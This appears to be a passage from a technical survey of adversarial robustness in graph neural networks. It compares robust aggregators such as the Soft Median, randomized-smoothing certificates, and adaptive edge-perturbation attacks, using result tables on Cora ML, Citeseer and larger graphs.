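For a network with two layers, this gives $\delta_2 \le b_2 + s_2 b_1$. The error stays bounded after the second layer as long as clean messages have the majority in every neighborhood, but the bound can grow considerably. If the hidden layer has 64 coordinates and every weight in a column of the second matrix has an absolute value of 0.1, then $s_2 = 6.4$, and a first-layer error of 0.05 could add as much as 0.32 to a class score. This figure is pessimistic because it requires the errors in all 64 coordinates to be at their maximum and to push the score in the same direction. A third layer would introduce another such factor.

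This calculation does not work for the medoid. If three messages form an equilateral triangle, each has the same total distance to the others, so an arbitrarily small movement can change which one is the medoid and make the estimate jump by the full length of a side. The Soft Medoid changes smoothly at any temperature above zero, but more steeply as the temperature falls. A low temperature that suppresses a distant outlier can therefore also magnify small errors from the previous layer.

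Soft Median PPRGo avoids the problem because it aggregates only once.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, a recent thesis, studies how errors grow in networks without robust aggregation. It defines a model's expected vulnerability as the probability that a change to the graph within a given budget moves the output by more than a set threshold, and derives upper bounds on this probability from the sensitivity of each message-passing layer to its inputs. The bounds cover the GCN and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums messages without dividing by degree, but not medians.

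The analysis connects robustness to the weight matrices. An orthonormal matrix rotates vectors without stretching them, so it does not enlarge errors. The thesis uses this in GCORN, a version of the GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal during training. GCORN defends against changes to node features, but the same idea could limit the growth of aggregation errors in a median network. The thesis's robustness measure is a probability, though, so it could be low even when a few edges are very harmful. A lemma in the thesis connects the measure to the usual worst-case definition of robustness.

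Liang and colleagues discuss a related bound for GCNs that classify whole graphs. It grows with the product of the layers' weight norms, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. But it limits the effect of changes to the learned weights, not to the edges.

Another fact in their paper is more useful here. The GCN's degree normalization keeps the norm of the matrix that combines the messages at or below 1, whatever edges the graph contains. It follows that the outputs of a GCN with $L$ layers satisfy

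$$\|\mathbf{H}^{(L)}\|_F \ \le\ \|\mathbf{X}\|_F \prod_{l=1}^{L}\|\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the length of all the node vectors joined into one. If every feature vector in the smaller Cora graph has length 1, then $\|\mathbf{X}\|_F$ is about 50. An undefended GCN therefore also has a bounded output after any number of layers, even if the attacker can change every edge in the graph. A bound of this kind evidently does not keep its predictions correct.

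### Crossing the decision boundary

In the last layer of a GCN, the aggregation produces one score per class, and the highest score determines the label. Let $g$ be the gap between the correct class and the runner-up on the clean graph. If an attack changes no score by more than $\delta$, the gap shrinks by at most $2\delta$, so the label is safe if

$$g > 2\delta.$$

Checking this requires a number for $\delta$ and the gap at each node. A breakdown point provides neither.

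The two sets of messages from the section on maximum bias show how the spread of the clean messages affects the label. Suppose that a positive aggregate means the correct class and a negative one means another class. If the clean messages are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, four false messages can lower the median no further than 0.8, so the label stays correct. If the clean messages are −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, their median is also 1.0, but two false messages at −10 lower it to −1 and make the label wrong. The median's breakdown point is the same in both cases.

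If most messages are clean, the median of each class score stays within the range of the clean scores for that class. The median therefore guarantees the correct label if every clean score for the correct class is higher than every clean score for any other class. This condition applies to the scores at the last layer, after any changes in earlier layers.

Real neighborhoods often contain nodes from more than one class. About 20% of the edges in the smaller Cora graph join papers on different topics, so a typical node with four neighbors may well have one from another class. Suppose that the node's own message and three of its neighbors' messages are at 1, while the fourth neighbor's is at −1. If an attacker adds four false messages at −1, five of the nine messages are at −1, and so is the median. The false messages are a minority, and none is an outlier, since each is identical to a genuine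 message. The error is within the bound that the theory allows, but the predicted label is wrong because the attacker needed only a majority of messages for the wrong class, which is easier to get than a majority of false messages.

Soft estimators can give the wrong label even when all the clean messages agree. If four false messages at −10 join the five clean ones between 0.8 and 1.2, the median is 0.8. With $T = 10$, the Soft Median still has a breakdown point of one half, but its value is −1.39 because each false message has about a third of the weight of a clean one.

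A temperature of 10 is high for a small citation graph. In 2021 Geisler and colleagues usually chose 0.2 or 0.5 for the Soft Median on their small datasets, and found that the best temperature rose with graph size. They used 0.5 for the Soft Medoid on most graphs and 5 on arXiv.

The effect of the temperature $T$ also depends on the scale of the messages. Dividing every message by 10 has the same effect on the Soft Median's weights as raising $T$ from 1 to 10. The network learns the weight matrices that set this scale, so training can make the aggregation more or less like a mean without changing $T$ or the breakdown point.

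Whether an error changes the label depends on its direction as well as its size. An error that raises all class scores equally leaves the label unchanged, while a much smaller one can change the label if it lowers the correct class's score and raises the runner-up's.

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge the gap when they discuss limitations. They call the best possible breakdown point a well-established indicator of robustness, but write that it "does not prove adversarial robustness". They warn that their defense, like most others, can give a false sense of security, and they advise anyone who uses it to test the specific application with attacks and, where possible, certificates, which prove that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction.

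## Certified robustness under random edge noise

The known bounds on the aggregate are too loose to give useful certificates, so researchers have used randomized smoothing, which works for any network. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) adapted it to graphs in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. Geisler and colleagues made it the main test of the Soft Medoid in the same year.

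### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing makes thousands of copies of the graph and flips some edges at random in each. The trained network classifies the node in every copy, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction. The robustness certificate applies only to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to a single run of the original network on the actual graph.

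The noise needs separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges, because a graph has far more unlinked pairs of nodes than edges. If every pair had a 1% chance of flipping, the average node in Cora ML would gain about 28 random neighbors, compared with about six real ones. Geisler and colleagues gave each existing edge a 40% chance of being deleted and each unlinked pair a 0.1% chance of gaining an edge, which adds about 2.8 random neighbors per node. They used both kinds of noise together and each kind alone.

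Suppose the noise only adds edges, and an attacker inserts one false edge. Every noisy copy of the attacked graph contains this edge, but only 0.1% of the noisy copies of the clean graph do. That 0.1% has the same distribution as the noisy copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, it includes every copy of the clean graph that is classified differently from the majority. The attack therefore cannot change the prediction if these minority copies make up less than half of the 0.1%, or 0.05% of all noisy copies of the clean graph.

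The same reasoning works for deletions and for several changes. If the noise makes each change with probability $p$, then $r$ changes cannot alter the prediction as long as

$$\text{share of dissenting copies} \ <\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,p^{\,r}.$$

This rule follows from the analysis by Bojchevski and colleagues of noise that only adds or only deletes edges. It demands much more agreement for insertions than for deletions:

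| Edge changes | Agreement needed for deletions | Agreement needed for insertions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.95% |
| 2 | 92% | 99.99995% |
| 5 | 99.5% | practically 100% |

Geisler and colleagues used 10,000 randomly perturbed copies of the graph. Even if all of them yield the same prediction, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that a random copy yields it with probability at least 99.97%. This is enough to certify one insertion, or seven to eight deletions. Certifying two insertions would take about six million copies, all with the same prediction. A higher probability of adding edges would relax the requirement, but the random edges would soon outnumber the real ones.

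### Measures of certified robustness

Geisler and colleagues count a node only if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly. The certification ratio $R(r_a, r_d)$ is the share of nodes that it labels correctly and that have a certificate against $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges. $R(0,0)$ is therefore the smoothed classifier's accuracy. To compare models with a single number, they add up the ratios for all other budgets and call the result the accumulated certifications:

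$$\mathrm{AC} = -R(0,0) + \sum_{r_a,\,r_d} R(r_a, r_d).$$

The average certified radius is the largest number of edge changes against which a node's prediction is certified, averaged over the correctly classified nodes. For example, if a classifier labels 80% of nodes correctly, and 50% of all nodes are correct and certified against one deletion, including 10% that are also certified against two, then its accumulated certifications for deletions are 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Its average certified radius is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

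Because this setup can certify at most one insertion, the accumulated certifications for added edges equal the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified against one inserted edge.

### Results on Cora ML

The table shows the results on Cora ML, averaged over three runs, with noise that only adds or only deletes edges. AC stands for accumulated certifications, and clean accuracy is the accuracy of the original network without smoothing. APPNP is an undefended network that computes class scores from each node's features and then spreads them over the graph with personalized PageRank.

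| Model | AC, added edges | Average radius, added | AC, deleted edges | Average radius, deleted | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 0.25 | 4.42 | 5.37 | 82.3 |
| GCN with diffusion | 0.20 | 0.25 | 4.33 | 5.25 | 83.5 |
| APPNP | 0.39 | 0.47 | 4.61 | 5.53 | 84.1 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.08 | 0.11 | 2.39 | 3.14 | 77.2 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.39 | 5.43 | 77.5 |
| RobustGCN | 0.12 | 0.15 | 3.99 | 5.03 | 79.3 |
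| Soft Medoid without diffusion, T = 50 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 4.44 | 5.41 | 82.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median with diffusion | 0.32 | 0.41 | 4.61 | 5.71 | 80.1 |
| Medoid with diffusion | 0.51 | 0.73 | 4.62 | 6.28 | 72.4 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 1 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 4.71 | 5.70 | 82.3 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 4.80 | 5.98 | 79.5 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 4.91 | 6.31 | 77.0 |

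The Soft Medoid with diffusion raised the share of nodes certified against one edge insertion from 21% to up to 66%. At T = 1, it reached 52% with the same clean accuracy as the GCN. Neither diffusion alone nor the Soft Medoid alone raised the share, although at T = 50 the Soft Medoid is close to a weighted sum.

The average radius for insertions stayed below one edge even for the best model, partly because no model could score above 1 on the test. For deletions, the limit was seven to eight, and the GCN already had a radius of 5.37, which left little room for improvement.

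The two medians, the medoid, and the Soft Medoid at any temperature all have a breakdown point of one half. Yet with diffusion, the share of nodes certified against one edge insertion ranged from 32% for the coordinate-wise median to 66% for the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2. The undefended APPNP, at 39%, beat the coordinate-wise median and was also more accurate on the clean graph. Geisler and colleagues emphasize that the Soft Medoid more than tripled the GCN's result, but it improved on APPNP's by only about 70%.

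When both the noise and the attacker could add and delete edges, accumulated certifications were 1.84 for the GCN, 3.37 for APPNP and 5.60 for the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2. This setup can certify robustness to up to two edge insertions, because the noise sometimes deletes the edges the attacker adds.

### What a certificate against one edge means

A certificate against one insertion covers every possible false edge, a guarantee that no attack algorithm could establish by sampling. This guarantee is demanding because the best single insertion changed about 80% of a GCN's predictions in Chen and colleagues' exhaustive test. But the attacks in earlier sections change many more edges. For example, a global attack on 5% of Cora ML's edges makes 399 changes.

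A node can be certified against an insertion only if the original network gives it the same class in nearly all of 10,000 randomly altered graphs. The results therefore depend on how stable each network is under random edges. The original network could be very stable under this noise and still fail against a well-chosen edge, because random neighbors come from many classes and their effects partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose neighbors that all favor the same wrong class.

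A low certified robustness score doesn't prove that a network is easy to attack. In the transfer tests, SVD-GCN withstood Nettack about as often as the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2, but only 8% of its nodes had a certificate against an edge insertion. Its simplified adjacency matrix may protect it well against a few adversarial edges around one target but poorly against thousands of random edges across the graph. GCN-Jaccard's score of 0.01 is harder to explain, because the method deletes edges between dissimilar papers, which should remove some of the random ones.

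Certificates against deletions can also help if an attacker has already inserted false edges because, as Bojchevski and colleagues point out, the unknown clean graph is then the observed graph with some edges deleted. If a prediction on the observed graph has a certificate against five deletions, then up to five inserted edges cannot have changed it. This assumes that the false edges didn't affect training. The radii in the table may be too optimistic for this purpose because Geisler and colleagues measured them on a clean graph. On an attacked graph, a prediction that five false edges have changed cannot have a valid certificate against five deletions.

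Smoothing has little effect on accuracy. The GCN's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.6%, while the Soft Medoid's at T = 0.2 rose slightly. The main drawback is computing time, because each set of predictions takes thousands of passes through the network. Geisler and colleagues warned in 2021 that this might be too slow for large graphs.

### Temperature and accuracy

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 on Cora ML increased the share of nodes certified against an insertion by 14 percentage points but reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 points. The trade-off was more favorable on Citeseer:

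| Model | Citeseer: AC, added edges | Citeseer: clean accuracy (%) | PubMed: AC, added edges | PubMed: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.11 | 71.2 | 0.22 | 76.0 |
| GCN with diffusion | 0.09 | 70.3 | 0.24 | 76.4 |
| APPNP | 0.23 | 72.4 | – | – |
| RobustGCN | 0.09 | 71.9 | – | – |
| Coordinate-wise median with diffusion | 0.15 | 72.5 | – | – |
| Medoid with diffusion | 0.24 | 67.3 | – | – |
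| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 1 | 0.32 | 71.1 | 0.47 | 76.1 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.5 | 0.48 | 70.9 | 0.56 | 75.1 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 0.60 | 70.5 | 0.66 | 72.9 |

On Citeseer, the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2 had more than five times the GCN's accumulated certifications for added edges and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The coordinate-wise median was only slightly better than the GCN.

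Geisler and colleagues tested a wide range of temperatures on Cora ML and found that robustness peaked near T = 0.2. Below that, both robustness and accuracy declined, which they suggest is because the Soft Medoid then ignores all but one message. Consistent with this explanation, the medoid, which is the limit at zero temperature, was less accurate than the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2 on both Cora ML and Citeseer, and had fewer certificates. They recommend temperatures between 0.2 and 1.

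Small differences between neighboring temperatures on Cora ML may be due to chance. The reported error for the accumulated certifications is 0.09 at T = 1 and 0.08 at T = 0.5, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.60 is within the error. The GCN differs from all three Soft Medoid settings by much more than the error.

### Nodes with few neighbors

The Soft Medoid with diffusion improved certified robustness most for low-degree nodes, where its accumulated certifications were up to eight times the GCN's. Without diffusion, the Soft Medoid became effective only as node degree increased.

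The noise explains part of this pattern. On Cora ML, the noise that only adds edges gives a node with two neighbors at least three random neighbors in about 53% of the copies. Its genuine messages are therefore outnumbered in most copies, but a certificate against one insertion requires the same prediction in nearly all of them. Diffusion reduces this problem by supplying more messages.

### Certificates for the Soft Median

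In 2021 Geisler and colleagues repeated the test with the Soft Median and reported the results in an appendix:

| Graph | Model | AC, added and deleted | AC, added | AC, deleted | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | GCN | 1.84 | 0.21 | 4.41 | 82.3 |
| | Soft Medoid GDC | 5.50 | 0.64 | 4.78 | 81.4 |
| | Soft Median GDC | 5.70 | 0.66 | 4.90 | 83.3 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 1.24 | 0.11 | 3.88 | 71.0 |
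| | Soft Medoid GDC | 3.64 | 0.49 | 4.33 | 70.5 |
| | Soft Median GDC | 4.43 | 0.57 | 4.31 | 72.8 |

The Soft Median matched the best Soft Medoid result from 2020 on Cora ML without losing accuracy, and it was more accurate than the GCN on both Cora ML and Citeseer. The table has no error estimates, so the Soft Median's small lead over the Soft Medoid on Cora ML may not be meaningful. The lead is larger on Citeseer, although the Soft Median had been slightly less robust than the Soft Medoid under transfer attacks.

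### Certifying many predictions together

An ordinary certificate considers each node separately, as if the attacker could build a different graph for every target. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) accounts for the fact that a global attacker has to use one graph for all of them. In a two-layer network, a change affects only predictions within two links of it, so an attacker with a limited budget can reach only some of the nodes. The method uses the ordinary certificates to calculate the most predictions that a single set of changes could affect. For a GCN on Citeseer, this raised the average certified radius for deleted words from about 7 to 352.

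In one experiment on Cora ML, 88.3% of the Soft Medoid's predictions were certifiably stable with 21 words deleted anywhere in the graph, compared with 76.9% for the GCN and 74% for RobustGCN. These percentages include predictions that are stable but wrong, so they are not comparable with the certification ratios above.

The result is surprising because Geisler and colleagues had found that the Soft Medoid had fewer certificates than the GCN against feature changes on Cora ML. Their test also allowed added words and counted only correct predictions, which may explain the difference. Their Soft Medoid also used diffusion, while the later version apparently did not, since its predictions depended only on nodes up to two links away.

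The collective method also works for deleted edges, but it offers no advantage for added ones. An attacker who can add edges can bring any node within two edges of any other, and so could affect any prediction.

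## Results under adaptive attacks

Most attacks in the earlier sections exploit weaknesses of an undefended GCN. An adaptive attack searches for edges that harm the defended model. Geisler and colleagues attacked their own defense, the Soft Median, this way in 2021, when few researchers did the same with theirs.

### Direct attacks on the Soft Median

The global attacks on Soft Median GDC used PR-BCD and GR-BCD, a greedy version of PR-BCD that flips the edges with the largest gradients and rarely reverses a flip. The table shows accuracy (%) on the larger version of Cora ML when each model is attacked directly, for different shares of changed edges.

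| Attack | Model | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-BCD | GCN | 78.9 | 69.9 | 61.9 | 47.5 | 33.3 | 14.8 |
| | GDC | 80.8 | 74.9 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.3 | 39.6 |
| | Soft Median GDC | 80.7 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| PR-BCD | GCN | 79.2 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 47.8 | 30.9 | 14.1 |
| | GDC | 79.9 | 71.1 | 64.5 | 53.2 | 45.7 | 40.0 |
| | Soft Median GDC | 79.6 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 52.3 |

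The Soft Median had a smaller advantage under adaptive attacks than under transfer attacks. With 10% of the edges changed, its accuracy was 69.0% when PR-BCD targeted it directly, compared with 75.2% when PR-BCD targeted a GCN. Its lead fell from 10.7 points to 5.5 over the GCN and from 7.8 to 4.5 over plain diffusion.

The Soft Median's lead over the GCN grows at larger attack budgets, but the MLP baseline, which reaches about 60% accuracy on this graph, then becomes the better choice. The GCN falls to roughly that level when 10% of the edges change, and the Soft Median does so somewhere between 25% and 50%.

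The choice of attack algorithm mattered as much as the choice of target. The greedy attack worked about as well as PR-BCD against the GCN, but much less well against the Soft Median, where a 25% budget left accuracy at 69.2% under the greedy attack and 61.5% under PR-BCD. Geisler and colleagues infer that in a GCN, the gradient on the clean graph predicts well how harmful an edge will be. With the Soft Median, the weight of a false message depends on which other messages arrive, so an attacker probably benefits from revising earlier choices. At a 10% budget, the greedy attack left accuracy at 74.9%, which on its own would suggest that a direct attack does hardly more damage than a transferred one.

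On Citeseer, the greedy attack with a 10% budget left the Soft Median at 66.4%, diffusion at 58.8% and the GCN at 55.4%.

### Local attacks on large graphs

Direct global attacks did not scale because the attacker needs gradients through the diffusion step. For this, Geisler and colleagues had to compute the diffusion with a matrix inverse, which takes time cubic in the number of nodes.

For a single target in PPRGo, they found a shortcut. Changing the target's own links alters only one row of the random-walk matrix. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix whose inverse gives the PageRank scores, up to a constant factor. Let $\mathbf{u}$ mark the target's row and $\mathbf{v}$ contain the changes to it. The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives the new inverse from the old one:

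$$(\mathbf{B} + \mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top)^{-1} = \mathbf{B}^{-1} - \frac{\mathbf{B}^{-1}\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{B}^{-1}}{1 + \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{B}^{-1}\mathbf{u}}.$$

The result is differentiable. Because PPRGo keeps only the largest scores for each node, the resources required do not grow with the size of the graph.

Each run had 40 correctly classified targets: the ten with the most confident predictions, the ten with the least confident, and 20 chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of targets for which PR-BCD changed the prediction at each budget, given as a share of the target's degree.

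| Graph | Model | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | GCN | 29.2 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 95.8 |
| | PPRGo | 13.3 | 31.7 | 42.5 | 58.3 |
| | Soft Median PPRGo | 12.5 | 20.8 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| Products | GCN | 88.3 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| | PPRGo | 68.3 | 85.8 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| | Soft Median PPRGo | 10.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.0 |
| Papers100M | PPRGo | 90.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| | Soft Median PPRGo | 25.0 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 30.0 |

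On Papers100M, the Soft Median cut the attack's success rate from about 90% to about 30% when the attacker's budget of edge changes was a quarter of the target node's degree. The success rate does not always rise with the budget, probably because the targets differ from one budget to another. For example, a budget of 10% lets the attacker change an edge only at nodes with at least ten neighbors.

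The paper's main text gives a success rate of 1% for Products at half the target's degree, but its detailed table gives 14.2%. The 1% matches the result for DICE, a much weaker attack that picks its changes largely at random.

These are the most favorable adaptive results for any estimator covered so far. The two models differ only in the aggregation, and the attack targets each one directly. The results also show that plain PPRGo is less robust than the global transfer attacks suggested, where it looked almost as robust on Products as the Soft Median version.

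One reason for caution is that the attack searched only a small share of the possible edges. On Papers100M, PR-BCD considered 2,500 candidate edges at a time for 30 steps, which Geisler and colleagues found sufficient. It therefore covered at most 75,000 of 111 million possible neighbors, or less than 0.1%. Many of these could work against a plain weighted average, but an attack on the Soft Median needs a node that favors the wrong class and is still close enough to the genuine messages to keep its weight. Such nodes may be rarer. Distant candidates also have almost no weight, so their gradients are close to zero and give the attack little guidance.

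### Seven defenses attacked directly

Mujkanovic and colleagues carried out the broadest study of adaptive attacks on these methods. They sorted 49 published defenses by strategy and selected seven before running any experiments, usually the most cited in each group. Soft Median GDC represented robust aggregation. The other six were RobustGCN, GNNGuard, GCN-Jaccard, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, which learns a cleaned graph together with the model's weights, and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered node features.

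The experiments used the smaller Cora graph and Citeseer, with five random splits of each and 10% of the nodes for training. They tested every defense against evasion and poisoning attacks, both global and local. The attack budget was up to 15% of all edges for global attacks and up to twice the target node's degree for local attacks. Each split had 120 target nodes, with between 1 and 25 neighbors each.

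No single algorithm is best against every model, so they ran several and kept the strongest result at each budget:

- Global evasion: PGD and a simpler attack that uses a single gradient.
- Global poisoning: Metattack, transferred evasion attacks and a new attack called Meta-PGD. Like Metattack, Meta-PGD differentiates through the training run, but it can revise earlier edge flips.
- Local attacks: Nettack, PGD, the single-gradient attack and a greedy brute-force search, which tries every edge change at the target and its neighbors and keeps the most harmful one. For local poisoning, they retrained the models on the graphs from the evasion attacks.

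They also tried the most damaging graphs for each model on all the others.

Many defenses did poorly with their original settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned them for robustness while keeping clean accuracy constant. They retuned the GCN the same way, since an untuned baseline would have made the defenses look better. Retuning helped most models, but it did not substantially improve GNNGuard, or the Soft Median on Cora ML.

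To summarize global attacks in one number, they measured how far a model stays above the MLP baseline. If $c(b)$ is the accuracy after the strongest attack with budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the model falls to the MLP's level, the relative area under the curve is

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

The rescaled integral is 0% for an MLP and 100% for perfect accuracy. It stops at $b_0$ because beyond that point an operator should discard the edges altogether. For local attacks, the measure is the ordinary area under the accuracy curve.

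Compared with transfer attacks from a standard GCN, the adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a drop in the margin over the MLP rather than in accuracy itself. For example, if the MLP is 65% accurate and a defense scores 80% under a transfer attack but 74% under an adaptive one, its margin falls from 15 points to 9, a 40% drop.

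Almost half of the defenses did worse than the GCN under global attacks, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. In 2020, SVD-GCN had withstood Metattack better than the Soft Medoid, but the adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy to 24% in one global setting and 9% in the other, with at most 5% of the edges changed. SVD-GCN filters out most false edges but preserves links to nodes of very high degree, so the attack added edges to those nodes. The researchers took about three days to develop a first working version of this attack, compared with half an hour for the attack on GCN-Jaccard.

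Averaged over all models, the global attacks broke nodes of every degree at about the same rate, which contradicts the common assumption that global attackers concentrate on nodes with few neighbors. In local attacks, success did not depend on the target's degree as long as the attack budget was proportional to that degree.

### RobustGCN

Attacks on RobustGCN needed almost no adaptation. All the model's operations are differentiable, so an attacker can apply PGD directly. For attacks that differentiate through training, Mujkanovic and colleagues only had to increase a small constant to keep the computation stable.

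They name only GRAND and the Soft Median as keeping some of their robustness, so RobustGCN is among the defenses that offered no meaningful improvement over a GCN. This is consistent with its formulas, which do not measure whether a neighbor disagrees with the rest of the neighborhood. RobustGCN had not done much better under transfer attacks either.

### GNNGuard

The edges that GNNGuard removes for low similarity have no gradient, so a standard attack has no information about whether changing them would help. Mujkanovic and colleagues arranged the computation so that gradients could still reach these edges during the search, then tested the resulting graphs on the complete defense.

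The successful attacks connected nodes with very similar features, presumably to get past the filter. A NeurIPS reviewer had suggested this strategy before GNNGuard was published. Under these attacks, GNNGuard also lost most of its advantage over the GCN, although it had outperformed the other defenses in every comparison in its paper's main table.

### The Soft Median

A median depends only on the messages that arrive, so the gradient for adding an edge is zero for every node that is not yet a neighbor. To give the attack a usable gradient, Mujkanovic and colleagues also computed distances between the median and nodes outside the neighborhood during the search. They relaxed the step that keeps only the largest diffusion weights, and they started from graphs that had already reduced other models' accuracy.

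The Soft Median was more robust than RobustGCN and GNNGuard. It kept an advantage over the GCN in some settings, but a smaller one than Geisler and colleagues had reported, even though they had already attacked it directly. One sentence in the newer paper attributes this result to "Soft-Medoid-GCN", but the paper tested Soft Median GDC. It did not test the Soft Medoid or MedianGCN.

The local attack results may overstate the Soft Median's robustness. Brute-force search was the strongest local attack on most models, but Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run it on the Soft Median because recomputing the diffusion for every candidate edge would have taken too long.

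### Why attackers deleted more edges

The strongest attacks on every model mostly added edges. But deletions made up a larger share of the edge changes against GNNGuard and the Soft Median than against the other models, especially in local attacks.

GNNGuard's filter probably makes deleting genuine neighbors more attractive to an attacker because it blocks the most harmful insertions. The insertions that pass the filter do less damage because they connect similar nodes, which often belong to the same class. Deletion may also be attractive against the Soft Median because the estimator uses a median as its reference point, and deleting a low message shifts a median as far as adding a high one.

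Local but not global attacks on the Soft Median also favored similar nodes, though less strongly than attacks on GNNGuard did. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that in a local attack, the new neighbors must resemble the genuine ones to avoid losing weight as outliers. A global attack can change enough edges to shift what counts as an outlier. The local result fits the earlier analysis of nearby outliers, in which a moderately distant message moved the Soft Median much more than an extreme one.

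### The Soft Median against the MLP baseline

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, attacked many of the same defenses by running PGD directly on each model, with the same kind of data split and tuning as Mujkanovic and colleagues. They also included TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, two networks that smooth node vectors across edges and penalize large differences less heavily than a GCN implicitly does.

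The table shows accuracy (%) on the nodes targeted by local evasion attacks on Cora ML. Attack budgets are given as a share of the target node's degree. APPNP and GAT have no defense.

| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| APPNP | 84.7 | 50.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
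| GAT | 80.7 | 30.7 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| RobustGCN | 84.6 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 20.7 | 12.0 |

The Soft Median and TWIRLS clearly outperformed the GCN, but they were no better than the MLP once an attacker could change a fifth of the target's edges. When the attacker could change half the edges, the Soft Median was 9.9 points worse than the MLP and TWIRLS was 11.9 points worse. GNNGuard did about as well as the undefended APPNP.

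The Soft Median's accuracy drops most steeply between budgets of 100% and 150% of a node's degree. This roughly matches the breakdown point, since a node's clean messages stop outnumbering the false ones once the budget exceeds its degree. But more than half of the targets were already misclassified at 100%, so the breakdown point is little help in estimating accuracy at smaller budgets.

At a budget of 100%, the reported variation between splits is 11 points for the Soft Median and 9 for TWIRLS. The difference between the two may therefore be due to chance, but their lead over the GCN is far too large to be explained that way.

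For global evasion attacks on the same graph, with budgets as a share of all edges, the results were:

| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| APPNP | 86.3 | 75.8 | 69.7 | 60.3 | 53.8 | 49.0 |
| GAT | 83.5 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| RobustGCN | 85.7 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 59.8 | 52.8 | 46.1 |
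| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| TWIRLS | 84.2 | 77.3 | 72.9 | 66.9 | 62.4 | 58.7 |

The Soft Median was 5.9 points better than the GCN at a 10% budget. It fell below the MLP between 20% and 30%, while the GCN did so between 10% and 20%. RobustGCN was slightly worse than the GCN at every budget. GNNGuard was up to 3.3 points better than the GCN, but GAT, which has no defense, did better than GNNGuard at every budget.

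Hou and colleagues report that ElasticGNN performed about as well as the Soft Median and TWIRLS in local attacks and also fell below the MLP as the budget grew. The evidence about ElasticGNN is weaker because they did not know how to attack it adaptively and instead tested it on perturbed graphs that had damaged other models.

They describe these three as the only defenses in their preliminary comparison that improved notably, but their full results include other methods that came close. For example, GARNET, which builds a simplified version of the graph, reached 42.7% under local attacks at a budget of 100%, compared with 46.7% for the Soft Median.

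The local figures may be somewhat too high for all the defenses, because Hou and colleagues relied on PGD, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had found brute-force search stronger in most local attacks.

### GNNGuard in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about GNNGuard in their benchmark. It was the most effective defense on the three citation networks with homophily, ahead of GRAND. With one changed edge per target, the seven attacks changed its predictions for an average of 5.0% of targets in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning. The table shows the highest rate among the seven attacks.

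| Graph | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.1 | 8.4 | 33.5 | 10.3 |
| Citeseer | 34.5 | 4.7 | 36.4 | 6.0 |
| PubMed | 35.9 | 6.5 | 35.6 | 6.5 |

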